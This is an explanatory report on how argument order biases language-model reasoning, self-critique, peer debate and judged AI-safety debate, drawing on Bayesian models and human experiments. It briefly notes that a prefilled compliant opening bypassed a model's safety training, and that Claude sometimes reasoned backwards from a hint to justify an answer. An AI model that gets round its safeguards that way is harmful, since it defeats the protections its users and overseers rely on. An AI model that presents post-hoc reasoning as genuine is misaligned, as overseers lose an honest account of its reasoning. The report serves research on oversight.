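# How the order of generated arguments biases AI debate, self-critique and deliberation

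## How an early argument can shape the later ones

Order effects in machine reasoning are changes in a language model's arguments or conclusions caused by the order in which the arguments appear. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes its reasons one after another, and each new reason is based partly on the ones already written. Developers now have these models reason at length before answering, criticise their own drafts, argue with copies of themselves and debate before a judge. If the first argument shapes the later ones, a conclusion that seems to balance the reasons may depend partly on which one happened to come first.

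A town council might ask a model whether to close Mill Street to cars. In one run, the council asks for the reasons in favour, then the reasons against, then a recommendation. In another, it asks for the reasons against first. The model's objections and recommendation may differ between the two runs, even though the street and the model are the same.

### One token at a time

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, a model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. A program draws one token from this distribution, say "all", adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, and "the" now gets 0.77. This repeats until the answer is complete. Models that work this way are called autoregressive,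 and their earlier output affects the next token's probabilities just as the user's prompt does.

In symbols, if x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer:

P(y₁, …, y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The equation itself is harmless, since any probability distribution over sequences factors this way. If there is a problem, it comes from sampling the tokens from left to right and keeping each one. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) stresses that the model cannot roll back a token once it is in the text, so an early mistake may carry through the rest of the reasoning. The model can later write "no, that was wrong", but the mistake stays in the text, and whatever follows the correction is conditioned on both.

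If the council asked ten separate copies of the model for one reason each, and no copy saw another's reply, the replies would be independent samples. The split between for and against would then estimate the model's general leaning, much as a poll does. When the model lists ten reasons in one answer, each reason depends on the ones before it. The seventh, for example, is a draw from P(r₇ | x, r₁, …, r₆). If the first three reasons concern children walking to school, the model may go on to crossings and cycle paths and never mention the delivery lorries. Some of this dependence is useful, because ten independent copies would mostly repeat the same obvious point. Dependence makes bias possible but doesn't guarantee it, and only experiments can show how much bias there is.

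Some general evidence suggests that the start of a model's output strongly affects the rest. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reviews work in which researchers changed only the start. When they had a model continue from several likely first tokens instead of only the most likely one, it produced lines of reasoning that otherwise never appeared. Starting a reply with a few words of compliance was enough to bypass a model's safety training.

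GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral are all autoregressive, meaning they generate text from left to right, but some text models work differently. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) describes diffusion models such as LLaDA, which start from a fully masked text and fill in all the gaps in parallel. They can mask and rewrite doubtful words on a later pass, including words early in the text.

Planning is a more awkward complication, because the first reason a model writes need not be the first thing it settled. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, they found activity representing "rabbit", the word that would end the line. When they suppressed that activity, the line ended in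 "habit". When they gave Claude hard mathematics problems with a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead there. A model might similarly lean towards closing Mill Street before it writes a word, then choose reasons that support closing it.

It is less clear how far ahead such planning reaches. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* reports that models often choose a rhyme early, but that even large ones seldom plan far ahead. Couplets are very different from policy arguments, though, and neither result shows how much of a list of reasons is fixed in advance. Agreement between a list's first reasons and its conclusion is therefore weak evidence that the reasons shaped the conclusion, since a prior leaning could have produced both. To test for that influence, an experimenter has to impose the order from outside, as the council does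 with its two runs.

### Four settings

The simplest setting is one model reasoning alone. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) prompted models with a few worked examples that included the intermediate steps. Large models then wrote such steps themselves and did better on arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic problems. Eight examples were enough for Google's PaLM 540B to set a new record on a benchmark of mathematical word problems. Presumably the steps help because later ones can build on earlier ones, which also lets a lopsided start affect the conclusion. In each of the council's two runs, one model writes both lists, and its recommendation is conditioned on everything above it.

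In a self-critique loop, a model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the model first drafts an answer to a question, then writes feedback based on the question and the current draft. To revise, it receives the question and all the drafts and feedback so far. The loop repeats until it meets a stopping condition, with at most four rounds in the paper's tests. The model therefore always has an answer in front of it when it writes feedback. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used a similar loop to train a model to be harmless. After the model's first response to a provocative prompt, the researchers asked it to identify what was harmful in the response and then to rewrite it. On Mill Street, the model would start from a draft such as "close the street" and then look for problems with it. Its objections to that draft may well differ from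 the reasons against closure that it would list from scratch.

In peer debate, several models try to reach a joint answer. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had copies of a model answer a question separately. A program then pasted the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt and asked for an updated response, and repeated this over further rounds. Only the opening answers are independent samples, because each copy sees the others' answers before updating its own. Most of their tests used three copies and two rounds.

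Du and colleagues used simultaneous turns, in which no agent sees what the others write in the same round. In sequential turns, each agent sees what came before. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had three agents speak in a fixed order for four rounds, so only the first of the twelve replies in each debate came from an agent that had not seen another's words. Designs differ in many other ways, but *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 studies, found that most use a pattern in which every agent receives every other agent's words verbatim and a vote decides. These studies had adopted it more by convention than by comparing it with alternatives. The survey's definition of debate excludes a single agent reflecting on its own work.

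*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes judged debate for a different purpose, which is to help people supervise systems that can answer questions the people cannot. Two agents each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum. In an example about choosing a holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know anything about passports beforehand. The scheme depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

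Irving and colleagues saw that taking turns might help or hurt whoever speaks first, and they suggested simultaneous statements as one remedy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used simultaneous turns in their language-model version of debate, described in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters had access to a science-fiction story, and the judge had to answer a question about it without that access.

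### Generation order and presentation order

Generation order is the order in which models produce arguments, where earlier arguments can change the content of later ones. Presentation order is the order in which a reader or judge sees the arguments after their content is fixed.

Reversing the speaking order changes both what the debaters say and the order in which the judge reads it, so either could explain a different verdict. Suppose the advocate of closing Mill Street opens with the safety of schoolchildren. The opponent answers that point, perhaps by proposing a crossing guard. If the opponent instead opens with the lorries that have no other way to reach the shops, the advocate has to talk about loading hours. Reordering a finished transcript isolates the effect of reading order. The judge sees the same statements with the opponent's first, so only the order can explain a change of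 verdict.

A little notation shows how to separate the two in the council's case. The run with reasons for first yields a list f₁ and then a list against, a₂. The other run yields a₁ and then f₂. Let V(s, t) be the probability that a fresh reader, who wrote none of this, recommends closure after reading s and then t. Then

V(f₁, a₂) − V(a₁, f₂) = [V(f₁, a₂) − V(a₂, f₁)] + [V(a₂, f₁) − V(a₁, f₂)]

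The left-hand bracket compares the same two lists shown in both orders, so it measures the effect of presentation. The right-hand bracket compares lists from different runs, with the reasons against shown first both times, so it measures the effect of generation. Suppose the three probabilities are 70%, 64% and 45%. The gap between the runs is then 25 points, with 6 from presentation and 19 from generation. Using V(f₂, a₁) as the middle term instead might give a different split if position matters more for some arguments than for others, so a careful experiment would measure all four combinations.

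Transcripts of real exchanges can be hard to reorder. A rebuttal printed above the claim it rebuts looks out of place, and a judge may react to that. Statements written simultaneously do not answer each other within a round, so an experimenter can swap them without causing this problem. Khan and colleagues had their model judges assess each debate twice, once with the debaters' order swapped, which this report calls both-order judging. Separately, they used role swapping, in which the debaters exchange assigned answers and argue again, producing new arguments.

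Xu and colleagues found that an agent has more influence on the final answer when it speaks first, while Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found that later positions have more influence. These findings are less contradictory than they look, because the studies varied different kinds of order. Xu and colleagues changed who spoke first, which, as they note, alters the history of the debate and therefore what later speakers write. In Zhang's study, the agents wrote their opening viewpoints independently, and the experimenters then varied where each finished viewpoint appeared in the text that the agents used for their updates. Both findings could be true, since an early argument may prevail by steering what others write even if readers of fixed arguments lean towards the last one. This is only a possible reconciliation, because the studies also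 differ in models, tasks and rules. The two kinds of order also soon mix in Zhang's design, because once the agents have replied, the arrangement of the old viewpoints has already affected new text.

### What "order bias" can mean

If the council gets different recommendations from its two runs, at least four different things could be responsible, and each needs its own measurement.

Crowding out means producing fewer or weaker reasons for one side because the other side came first. For example, a model might list five solid reasons for closing Mill Street and then two weak ones against. To detect this, researchers can count the distinct reasons against, have raters who do not know the order score their strength, and compare the results with those from the same model when it lists the reasons against first. A second list may be short for other reasons, such as a length limit, so researchers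 also need to see what reasons against the model gives after writing an equally long list on an unrelated subject. Query theory, a psychological account of how people form preferences, predicts crowding out in humans.

The reasons may also be the same on both runs but carry different weight. Psychologists call the effect primacy when what comes first has more influence, and recency when what comes last does. To test for either, the experimenter has to keep the reasons the same and change their order. A finer test is to delete one reason, say the lorries, from a text where it comes early and from one where it comes late. If the deletion shifts the probability of recommending closure by ten percentage points in the early position and by two in the late one, the reason carried less weight when it came late.

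Commitment means keeping an early answer despite later reasons against it. One way to measure it is to compare each model's first answer with its last. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) does this for every member of a debate and finds that they rarely switched. But a model may keep its answer because it was right, or because it met only weak objections. A better test gives the same later reasons to a copy of the model that has not answered yet. If that copy recommends leaving the street open while the copy that already answered still recommends closing it, the early answer caused the difference.

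Some existing terms cover more than one of these categories. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes "Degeneration-of-Thought", in which a model that has become confident of an answer can no longer produce new thoughts by reflecting, even if the answer is wrong. This combines commitment with crowding out, and final answers alone would not distinguish the two. Xu and colleagues measure influence by asking each model the question alone, keeping the cases where the two sides disagree and the debate ends on one of their two answers, and counting how often each side prevails. Solo answers are the right baseline because earlier speakers have already influenced the replies inside the debate. But the measure captures the total effect of speaking order, so it cannot show whether the first speaker won by crowding out objections, carrying more weight or committing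 the others to an answer.

Finally, a judge may prefer a position, such as the side labelled A or the side printed first, whatever that side argues. A judge who sees the same transcript in both orders and picks A both times is choosing by position. Khan and colleagues found this pattern in language-model judges, and they also measured it in judges who saw only the question and the two possible answers. A tendency to discount late arguments cannot explain the pattern in that second group, because those judges saw no arguments.

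*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) controls content through its prompts, which give each debater a plan of what to argue and have it reply to a fixed version of the opponent's claim instead of the opponent's actual wording. The substance of a speech should therefore stay the same wherever it falls in the debate, which makes a judge's preference for a speaking position much easier to see. But crowding out can hardly occur, because neither side's words can change what the other has to say.

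## What formal models predict about argument order

If changing the order of arguments changes the conclusion, that shows bias only when order should not have mattered. Bayesian probability theory describes when it should not matter, but its requirements are stricter for a reasoner that produces its own reasons than for a reader of finished evidence.

### The Bayesian baseline

Suppose the council wants to know whether closing Mill Street would reduce injuries, and starts out thinking yes and no are equally likely. A study of a similar town has a result three times as likely if closures reduce injuries as if they don't. A local traffic count has a result twice as likely if they don't as if they do. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 3 for the study and by 1/2 for the count, so the odds go from 1:1 to 3:2, a probability of 60%. The council gets 60% whichever document it reads first.

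Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use this form for a judge who hears n items of evidence about a hypothesis H:

log-odds(H | e₁, …, e_n) = log-odds(H) + ev₁ + … + ev_n, where evᵢ = log [P(eᵢ | H) / P(eᵢ | not H)]

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. This version assumes that the items are independent once one knows whether H is true. Suppose a second study also favoured closure but drew on the same accident records as the first. Whichever of the two studies the council read second would then add less than it would alone. The general rule for two items is

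ev(e₁) + ev(e₂ | e₁) = ev(e₂) + ev(e₁ | e₂)

Both sides equal the log-ratio for the pair, so the order changes each item's share of the total but not the total itself. A reader who gives little weight to the later of two overlapping reasons is therefore not necessarily biased.

Even a perfect Bayesian may respond to order if the order is informative. If the advocate of closure opens with a small saving on road repairs, the council may infer that no stronger argument will follow. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) derives order effects from a Bayesian model of people answering questions by assuming they already believe that two of the questions are correlated. The baseline assumption that order has no effect is safest when the order is arbitrary and the reader has no reason to think otherwise.

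Recent language models come close to order independence when the evidence is fixed. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models ten biological findings and asked for the probability that a hypothesis was true. One finding strongly supported the hypothesis and the other nine were neutral. The researchers moved the supporting finding between first, fourth, seventh and tenth place, and measured the shifts in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. Putting the finding first changed GPT-5.6-Sol's answer by −0.03 decibans, indistinguishable from zero. It changed Claude Opus 5's by −0.27, enough to move a probability of 50% by about a point and a half. The open model Qwen3 showed primacy of 0.69 decibans, or about four points, when it answered at once, and 0.20 decibans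 when it reasoned first.

Igoe and colleagues also tested additivity by pairing a finding that supported the hypothesis with a mirror-image finding that counted against it. The response to the pair differed from the sum of the responses to each finding alone by 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6-Sol, 1.55 for Claude Opus 5 and 7.54 for Qwen3 without reasoning.

### When the reasoner writes its own reasons

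A model that lists reasons from its own knowledge receives no new data. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, illustrate the consequence with a headache drug trial. A language model sees the results for 50 of the 100 patients, then generates the other 50 one at a time. Any one set of invented patients may change its forecast for the next real patient, but averaged over many such sets, the forecast should equal the one it would have made without inventing any. This is the martingale property, which every Bayesian reasoner has. Falck and colleagues use the term "introspective hallucinations" for cases in which a model shifts its average prediction by querying itself.

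Applied to Mill Street, the property means that if a model puts 60% on recommending closure when the council asks directly, it should still put 60% on it, on average, after listing reasons in either order. The chain rule for generated text makes probabilities consistent only within one prompt, so it doesn't guarantee this consistency across the three prompts "recommend", "reasons for, then against" and "reasons against, then for". A real reasoner can also learn something by thinking, as it does when working out a sum, so a shift between the direct answer and the considered one isn't always an error. Comparing the two orders is a cleaner test because both runs allow the same amount of thinking.

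A perfect model of text could meet the standard wherever the text's probability does not depend on its order. Patients in a drug trial are an example, because every ordering of them is equally probable, which statisticians call exchangeability. De Finetti's theorem shows that any model that treats a sequence as exchangeable is in effect doing Bayesian inference about a hidden quantity, such as the drug's success rate. Human arguments are not exchangeable, because writers often concede a point before rebutting it and save their own side for the end. A perfect model of human writing might therefore treat an opening list of objections as evidence that the writer will end up approving.

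Falck and colleagues also point out that nothing in the transformer architecture makes trained models satisfy the martingale property, and small errors accumulate. If each generated item independently has a probability p of departing from the Bayesian pattern, the chance of at least one departure in m items is 1 − (1 − p)^m. For p = 1% and m = 100, that is 63%. Their experiments, on models that are now old, are consistent with this. After seeing 50 coin flips, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and the GPT-3 family mostly stayed within the Bayesian range while generating 25 more, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Deviations were more frequent over 100 flips.

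He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for the same failure in written reasoning. They had GPT-4o rate how strongly a model's text favoured an answer as the reasoning went on, and then fitted

change in belief = β₁ × starting belief + β₀ + error

For a Bayesian, β₁ is zero, because the starting belief already accounts for everything that could predict the change. He et al. found a positive β₁ in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject when models reasoned step by step, meaning that models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The average β₁ was 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasting questions and 0.103 for contested opinions from a Reddit forum. In forecasting, predictions were less accurate when β₁ was further from zero, so the drift looks like a real fault. The first reasons didn't necessarily cause it, because a model that opened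 cautiously and gave its settled view at the end would also produce a positive β₁.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude gave substantially different probabilities depending on whether they estimated the likelihoods before or after the priors and posteriors. A Bayesian would give the same numbers in any order, because they all describe one state of belief. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that models depart from Bayesian updating even when prompted to follow it, and that they discount weak later evidence that contradicts stronger earlier signals.

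### Belief adjustment and recency

Among the best-known accounts of how people depart from the baseline is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. A person holds a current belief, meets an item of evidence and moves the belief up or down. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* gives the general rule as

new belief = old belief + weight × (strength of evidence − reference point)

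When people judge whether a hypothesis is true, the reference point is 0 and the strength of evidence runs from −1 to +1. Evidence against the hypothesis has weight αP, where P is the current belief, and evidence in favour has weight β(1 − P). Here α and β are the person's sensitivities to the two kinds of evidence. The stronger the belief, the more it falls after evidence against it and the less it rises after evidence in favour. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, say that the same disconfirming item has more impact when the anchor is larger.

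Suppose a councillor starts with a belief of 0.5, has sensitivities of 1, and meets one item of strength +0.4 and one of −0.4. If the positive item comes first, the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 and then falls to 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.42. If the negative item comes first, the belief falls to 0.3 and then rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. In both cases the later item has more influence, which is a recency effect. A Bayesian who thought the two items equally strong would end at 0.5 in either order.

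With sensitivities of 1, the gap between the two orders always equals the product of the two strengths (here 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), whatever the starting belief. Strong opposed items should therefore produce more recency than weak ones. Items on the same side should produce none. For example, +0.4 and +0.2 take a belief of 0.5 to 0.76 in either order. Auditing researchers took up the prediction about same-side items early, and *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) sets it out for auditors, who revise their beliefs as evidence arrives.

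Experiments with people support the main prediction. In *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating* (Zhang, Johnson and Wang, 1996), 40 students identified aircraft on a simulated naval radar from two clues, the plane's route and its reply to a radio warning. After 50 trials with feedback, they had learned most of the true frequencies, but they still judged a plane with a hostile-looking route and a friendly-sounding reply to be friendlier when the reply came second. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) also found recency for conflicting evidence, with a larger effect when the items differed more in value. Training meant to help people understand the task did not remove the effect.

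Igoe's study found small position effects when one supporting finding was moved among neutral ones. Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model also predicts no position effect in this case, because neutral items have strength 0 and leave the belief unchanged. A near-zero result therefore fits their model as well as it fits Bayes. A sharper test would vary the order of strong findings that conflict. The model's prediction of recency also concerns people who report a belief after each item. A language model judging a debate usually gives one verdict at the end, so it need not behave the same way.

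Recency has other possible causes. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, people watched beads come out of a hidden box and estimated which box it was. Their final estimates leaned towards the later beads, and a model in which they underweight their prior belief at every step fits the pattern. In log-odds, such a rule is

new log-odds = ω × old log-odds + ev, with ω below 1

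This prediction differs from that of belief adjustment when all the evidence is on one side. With ω at 0.8 and a starting value of zero, a strong item worth 2 followed by a weak one worth 1 gives 2.6, and the reverse order gives 2.8, whereas belief adjustment predicts no difference. *An ACT-R Model of Order Effects* discusses another candidate, quantum probability, whose axioms allow the order of two judgments to matter.

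Intuition is a poor guide to which mechanism produces which order effect. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014) presents a formal model of confirmation bias that predicts recency, except in a "boomerang" regime where persuasion pushes people away from the persuader's opinion. Many psychologists have instead linked the bias to primacy, because it seems plausible that people defend the view they heard first.

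### Output interference and primacy

In memory research, output interference is the finding that recalling some items makes the remaining ones harder to recall. It acts before a person weighs their reasons, by affecting which ones come to mind. Query theory uses it to explain primacy, and experiments have found evidence of it in people.

In a toy version, a councillor knows four reasons for closing Mill Street and four against, each worth 0.5 in log-odds. When asked for the reasons in favour first, the councillor recalls all four, but then only two of those against. Weighing these six correctly gives log-odds of 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, or a probability of about 0.73. If the reasons against come first, the probability is about 0.27. Recalling all eight would give 0.5. The result favours the side asked about first, a primacy effect, because the councillor treats the six recalled reasons as if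 they were all the reasons.

The toy model gives the same result whenever producing the first list shortens the second, for any reason, and the reasoner does not correct for the missing arguments. It could therefore apply to a language model, even though a language model has no obvious counterpart to a memory that fails as it is used.

The two mechanisms can also act together and hide each other. Suppose a model writes four reasons for whichever side it takes first and two for the other. A fresh reader then goes through them in order under the belief-adjustment rule, starting at 0.5, with each reason having a strength of 0.2. The reader ends at 0.51 if the reasons for closure come first and at 0.49 if the reasons against come first. An experimenter who looked only at this two-point difference would conclude that order hardly matters.

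Swapping the order of the finished lists shows that two large biases have almost cancelled. When the reader sees the same four reasons for and two against, but with those against first, the belief ends at 0.72. The effect of presentation is therefore 0.51 − 0.72, or −21 points, and the effect of generation is 0.72 − 0.49, or +23 points. Their balance also depends on the strength of each reason, which has nothing to do with order. With a strength of 0.1 per reason, the for-first run ends at 0.54, which looks like primacy, and with a strength of 0.3 it ends at 0.43, which looks like recency.

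### The last word in a feature debate

In both of these mechanisms, someone mishandles the evidence. Order effects also occur without such mistakes in Kovařík and Carey's "feature debate", a simplified version of the judged debate that Irving and colleagues proposed.

In the model, the world is an infinite list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and both debaters know all of them. The question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the features. The debaters choose their answers simultaneously, and chance decides who argues first. They then take turns, and each argument truthfully reveals one new feature. After N arguments each, the judge, who began with correct prior probabilities, calculates the expected answer given the revealed features. If the judge's estimate is f̂ and the first and second debaters' answers are a₁ and a₂, the first debater's score is |f̂ − a₂|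 − |f̂ − a₁| and the second's is the negative of that, so the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate scores higher.

Suppose two debaters argue over whether the Mill Street shops would still get their deliveries after a closure. The back lane has a low bridge and floods in winter, and either problem would stop the lorries. But the haulier has bought lower vans, and the council has paid for a new drain. All four facts are true, so the right answer is yes, or 1. The judge doesn't know they are true, and gives each an independent probability of 10%. Each debater has one argument.

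Whoever speaks last can choose an argument that the other side has no chance to answer. If the advocate of closure speaks first, the best opening is to reveal one of the fixes, such as the vans. The opponent then reveals the flooding. The judge now knows of a problem and thinks there is only a 10% chance that it has a fix, so the final estimate is 0.10. If the opponent speaks first and reveals the flooding, the advocate replies with the drain, which fixes it. The only remaining doubt is whether the bridge has a problem with no fix, and the final estimate is 0.91.

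With optimal play, speaking last is never a disadvantage, because the last speaker chooses after seeing the opponent's move. Let L be the judge's final estimate when the first speaker wants a high number and the second a low one, and let H be the estimate when the roles are reversed. Then L ≤ H. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly those between L and H, and that a debater who speaks second gains an expected payoff of |a₁ − a₂|, which is their last-mover advantage. In the example, it can be as large as 0.91 − 0.10 = 0.81.

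The gap H − L also sets a minimum for the debate's worst-case error. Any answer between L and H is optimal, so the worst-case error is the distance from the truth to the farther end of that interval. This distance is smallest when the truth is the midpoint, (L + H)/2, so the worst-case error is at least half the gap, or about 0.41 here. The actual worst-case error is 0.90, because the truth is 1 and an optimal debater may answer 0.10. Kovařík and Carey's resulting practical rule is that if reversing the speaking order changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

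The last speaker's advantage comes entirely from the order in which the arguments are generated, so it differs from recency bias in a reader. The judge's estimate depends only on which features the debaters revealed, so shuffling a finished transcript would not change it. Judging the same transcript in both orders therefore cannot detect the advantage, and an experimenter would have to rerun the debate with the speakers reversed.

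The advantage also disappears when the arguments are independent evidence. Each debater then presents their strongest favourable arguments, whoever starts, and the log-odds add up to the same total. The gap in the deliveries example exists because the arguments interact. News of the drain is much stronger evidence once the judge has heard about the flooding.

### How far the debate result carries

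Part of the half-gap bound needs almost none of the game's assumptions. If a judge ends at 70% when one side speaks first and at 45% when the other does, at least one of those figures is 12.5 points or more from the truth, whether the difference comes from poor debaters, a biased judge or anything else. This guarantee is weak, especially for yes-or-no questions. If the true answer is yes, the 45% is off by 55 points. Language models also vary from run to run, so an experimenter needs many debates in each order to tell a real gap from noise.

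The rule works in one direction only, because a debate can have no gap between the two orders and still be badly wrong. In one of Kovařík and Carey's proofs, the answer is yes only if N + 1 conditions all hold. They do, but the judge considers this practically impossible until a debater has demonstrated every one. The honest debater can make only N arguments, one too few, and the opponent spends its turns on irrelevant features. The judge ends at 0 in both orders when the truth is 1. This is the largest possible error, and reversing the speakers would not reveal it.

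The prediction that the last speaker gains depends much more on the assumptions. Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters know everything and play optimally. They also rule out lying, because the judge can check one feature and punish a lie. Language models don't know everything, and a debater that lacks the right reply gains little from speaking last. The game also leaves out the broad claims real debaters make, which commit them to other claims. Kovařík and Carey expect such claims to help honest debaters. The game's judge is unrealistic too, because it updates perfectly on each feature but ignores that a debater selected it. A shrewder judge would expect the final speaker to raise whatever sounds most damaging and would give it less weight.

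Kovařík and Carey note that anchoring and framing might favour the first speaker in realistic debates. The direction of the bias therefore has to be measured, as experiments on peer debate and judged debate have done. Peer debate is further from the game than judged debate is, because its agents are looking for a joint answer and gain nothing from an argument that the others can't rebut.

Random or simultaneous turns would remove the unfairness to the debaters, as Kovařík and Carey say, but fairness does not ensure accuracy. With a random order in the deliveries example, the judge ends at 0.10 or 0.91 with equal probability, an average of about 0.51. Simultaneous statements give the same average, because the advocate has to guess which problem the opponent will raise and guesses right half the time. If each side gets a second argument, the advocate can reveal both the vans and the drain,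 and the judge reaches 1 in either order.

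## Human experiments on the order in which people list reasons

In the toy model of output interference, a councillor who starts with the reasons for closing Mill Street recalls four of them and then only two against. Psychologists have looked for this pattern in real decisions since 2007, mostly with small stakes such as the price of a mug or a three-month wait for a gift certificate. There is fairly good evidence that people who list one side's reasons first move towards that side, but weaker evidence on why they do so.

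### Query theory

Query theory holds that people often work out a preference when someone asks for it, instead of recalling a value they already have. Columbia Business School's *query theory and aspect listing* gives the example of choosing between a $40 gift card today and a $45 one in a week. One person may first think of a book they want to read right away, while another may first think that they need nothing at the moment, so the extra $5 is worth the wait. According to the theory, the first thought affects the thoughts that follow, and therefore the choice.

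*Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice* (Weber, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) sets out four assumptions about how people choose between taking something now and waiting. People break the choice into smaller questions, such as "Why take it now?" and "Why wait?" They answer these one at a time, starting with the reasons for the status quo, which is what they will get if they do nothing. They recall fewer reasons for the later question because answering the earlier one interferes with recall. The balance of the recalled reasons then determines the choice.

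The interference assumption rests on two findings from memory research. One is retrieval-induced forgetting, in which recalling some items from a memorised list suppresses the competing items. Someone who has learned a list of fruit and just recalled "apple" and "pear" may find it harder to recall "plum". The other is part-list cuing (Weber and colleagues call it part-set cuing), in which items a person has already recalled come to mind so easily that they keep intruding on the search for the rest.

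Both findings come from lists that people memorised for an experiment. Query theory extends them to knowledge people picked up long before, and to cues they give themselves. This is plausible, but experiments with word lists can't confirm it.

### Measuring the order of reasons

The usual method is called aspect listing. Participants type their thoughts one at a time before deciding, and later mark each thought as favouring one option, the other or neither. In Weber's first experiment, participants' codings correlated at .88 with those of raters who did not know which condition each participant was in.

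Researchers then summarise the order with the standardised median rank difference, or SMRD. For someone valuing a mug, it is

SMRD = 2 × (median rank of value-decreasing reasons − median rank of value-increasing reasons) / number of reasons

Suppose a person lists four reasons in this order: the mug is a good size, the colour is nice, the cupboard is full, and the handle looks weak. The two value-increasing reasons have ranks 1 and 2, with a median of 1.5. The two value-decreasing reasons have ranks 3 and 4, with a median of 3.5. The score is 2 × (3.5 − 1.5) / 4 = +1, because all the value-increasing reasons came first. If they had all come last, the score would be −1. If the person had alternated between the two kinds, starting with a value-increasing reason, the medians would be 2 and 3 and the score would be +0.5.

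Researchers have been careless about the sign. In *The reference dependence roots of inaction inertia*, Pogacar, Brigden and colleagues (2023) say that +1 means the positive thoughts came first, but their formula follows the original mug paper in subtracting the ranks the other way round, which would give such a list −1.

More seriously, the score partly measures how many reasons each side has. Many people list only three or four thoughts, often all on one side, and a one-sided list has no order to measure. Spälti, Brandt and Zeelenberg (2017), in *Memory retrieval processes help explain the incumbency advantage*, handle this by giving the missing side an imaginary place at the end of the list, so a list with only favourable reasons scores +1. In their three experiments, the order score correlated with the balance of reasons at between .77 and .91. A high score therefore can't show that early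 reasons crowded out later ones when people choose their own order, so the experimenter has to impose the order to test for that effect.

### The price of a mug

*Aspects of Endowment* (Johnson, Häubl and Keinan, 2007) applied query theory to the endowment effect, people's tendency to price an object higher when they own it. In the study, people selling a mug they owned priced it higher than potential buyers did.

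As Spälti and colleagues describe the results, sellers first thought of reasons that raised the mug's value, while buyers first thought of reasons that lowered it. This fits the theory, since a seller's status quo is having the mug and a buyer's is not having one. The order of the thoughts was also associated with the endowment effect, but an association alone can't show that the order affected the prices.

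A later experiment therefore controlled the order in which people listed their reasons. Reversing the order reduced the endowment effect, though Weber and colleagues, who include Johnson, say it eliminated the effect.

### Waiting for a gift certificate

Weber and colleagues studied a similar puzzle about patience. Their first experiment was an online survey of 176 people. Half learned that they might receive a $50 gift certificate that day, and could choose a larger one in three months instead. The other half learned that they might receive a $75 certificate in three months, and could choose a smaller one that day instead. One participant would actually receive a certificate, under rules that made it best to answer honestly.

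People were much less patient when taking the money now was the status quo. The researchers expressed patience as a discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives in a year. The factor averaged .34 among people considering a delay, which means wanting about $65 in three months in place of $50 now. It averaged .57 among people considering an earlier payment, which means accepting about $65 now in place of $75 in three months.

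Their thoughts followed the predicted pattern. People considering a delay tended to list impatient thoughts first, with an order score of +.22 (+1 means all the impatient thoughts came first). For people considering an earlier payment, the score was −.18. Impatient thoughts made up 39% of the list in the delay condition and 28% in the other. This difference is modest, about 0.4 of a thought in an average list of 3.6.

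In the second experiment, 112 new participants listed reasons for taking the certificate now and reasons for waiting, in an order that the researchers chose. The average discount factors were:

| Reasons listed first | Considering a delay | Considering an earlier payment |
|---|---|---|
| For taking it now | .28 | .48 |
| For waiting | .41 | .63 |

People used the natural order, beginning with the status quo, in the top left and bottom right cells, which differ by .35. In the other two cells they used the reversed order, and the gap of .07 was not statistically significant. Weber and colleagues concluded that reversing the order had eliminated the asymmetry.

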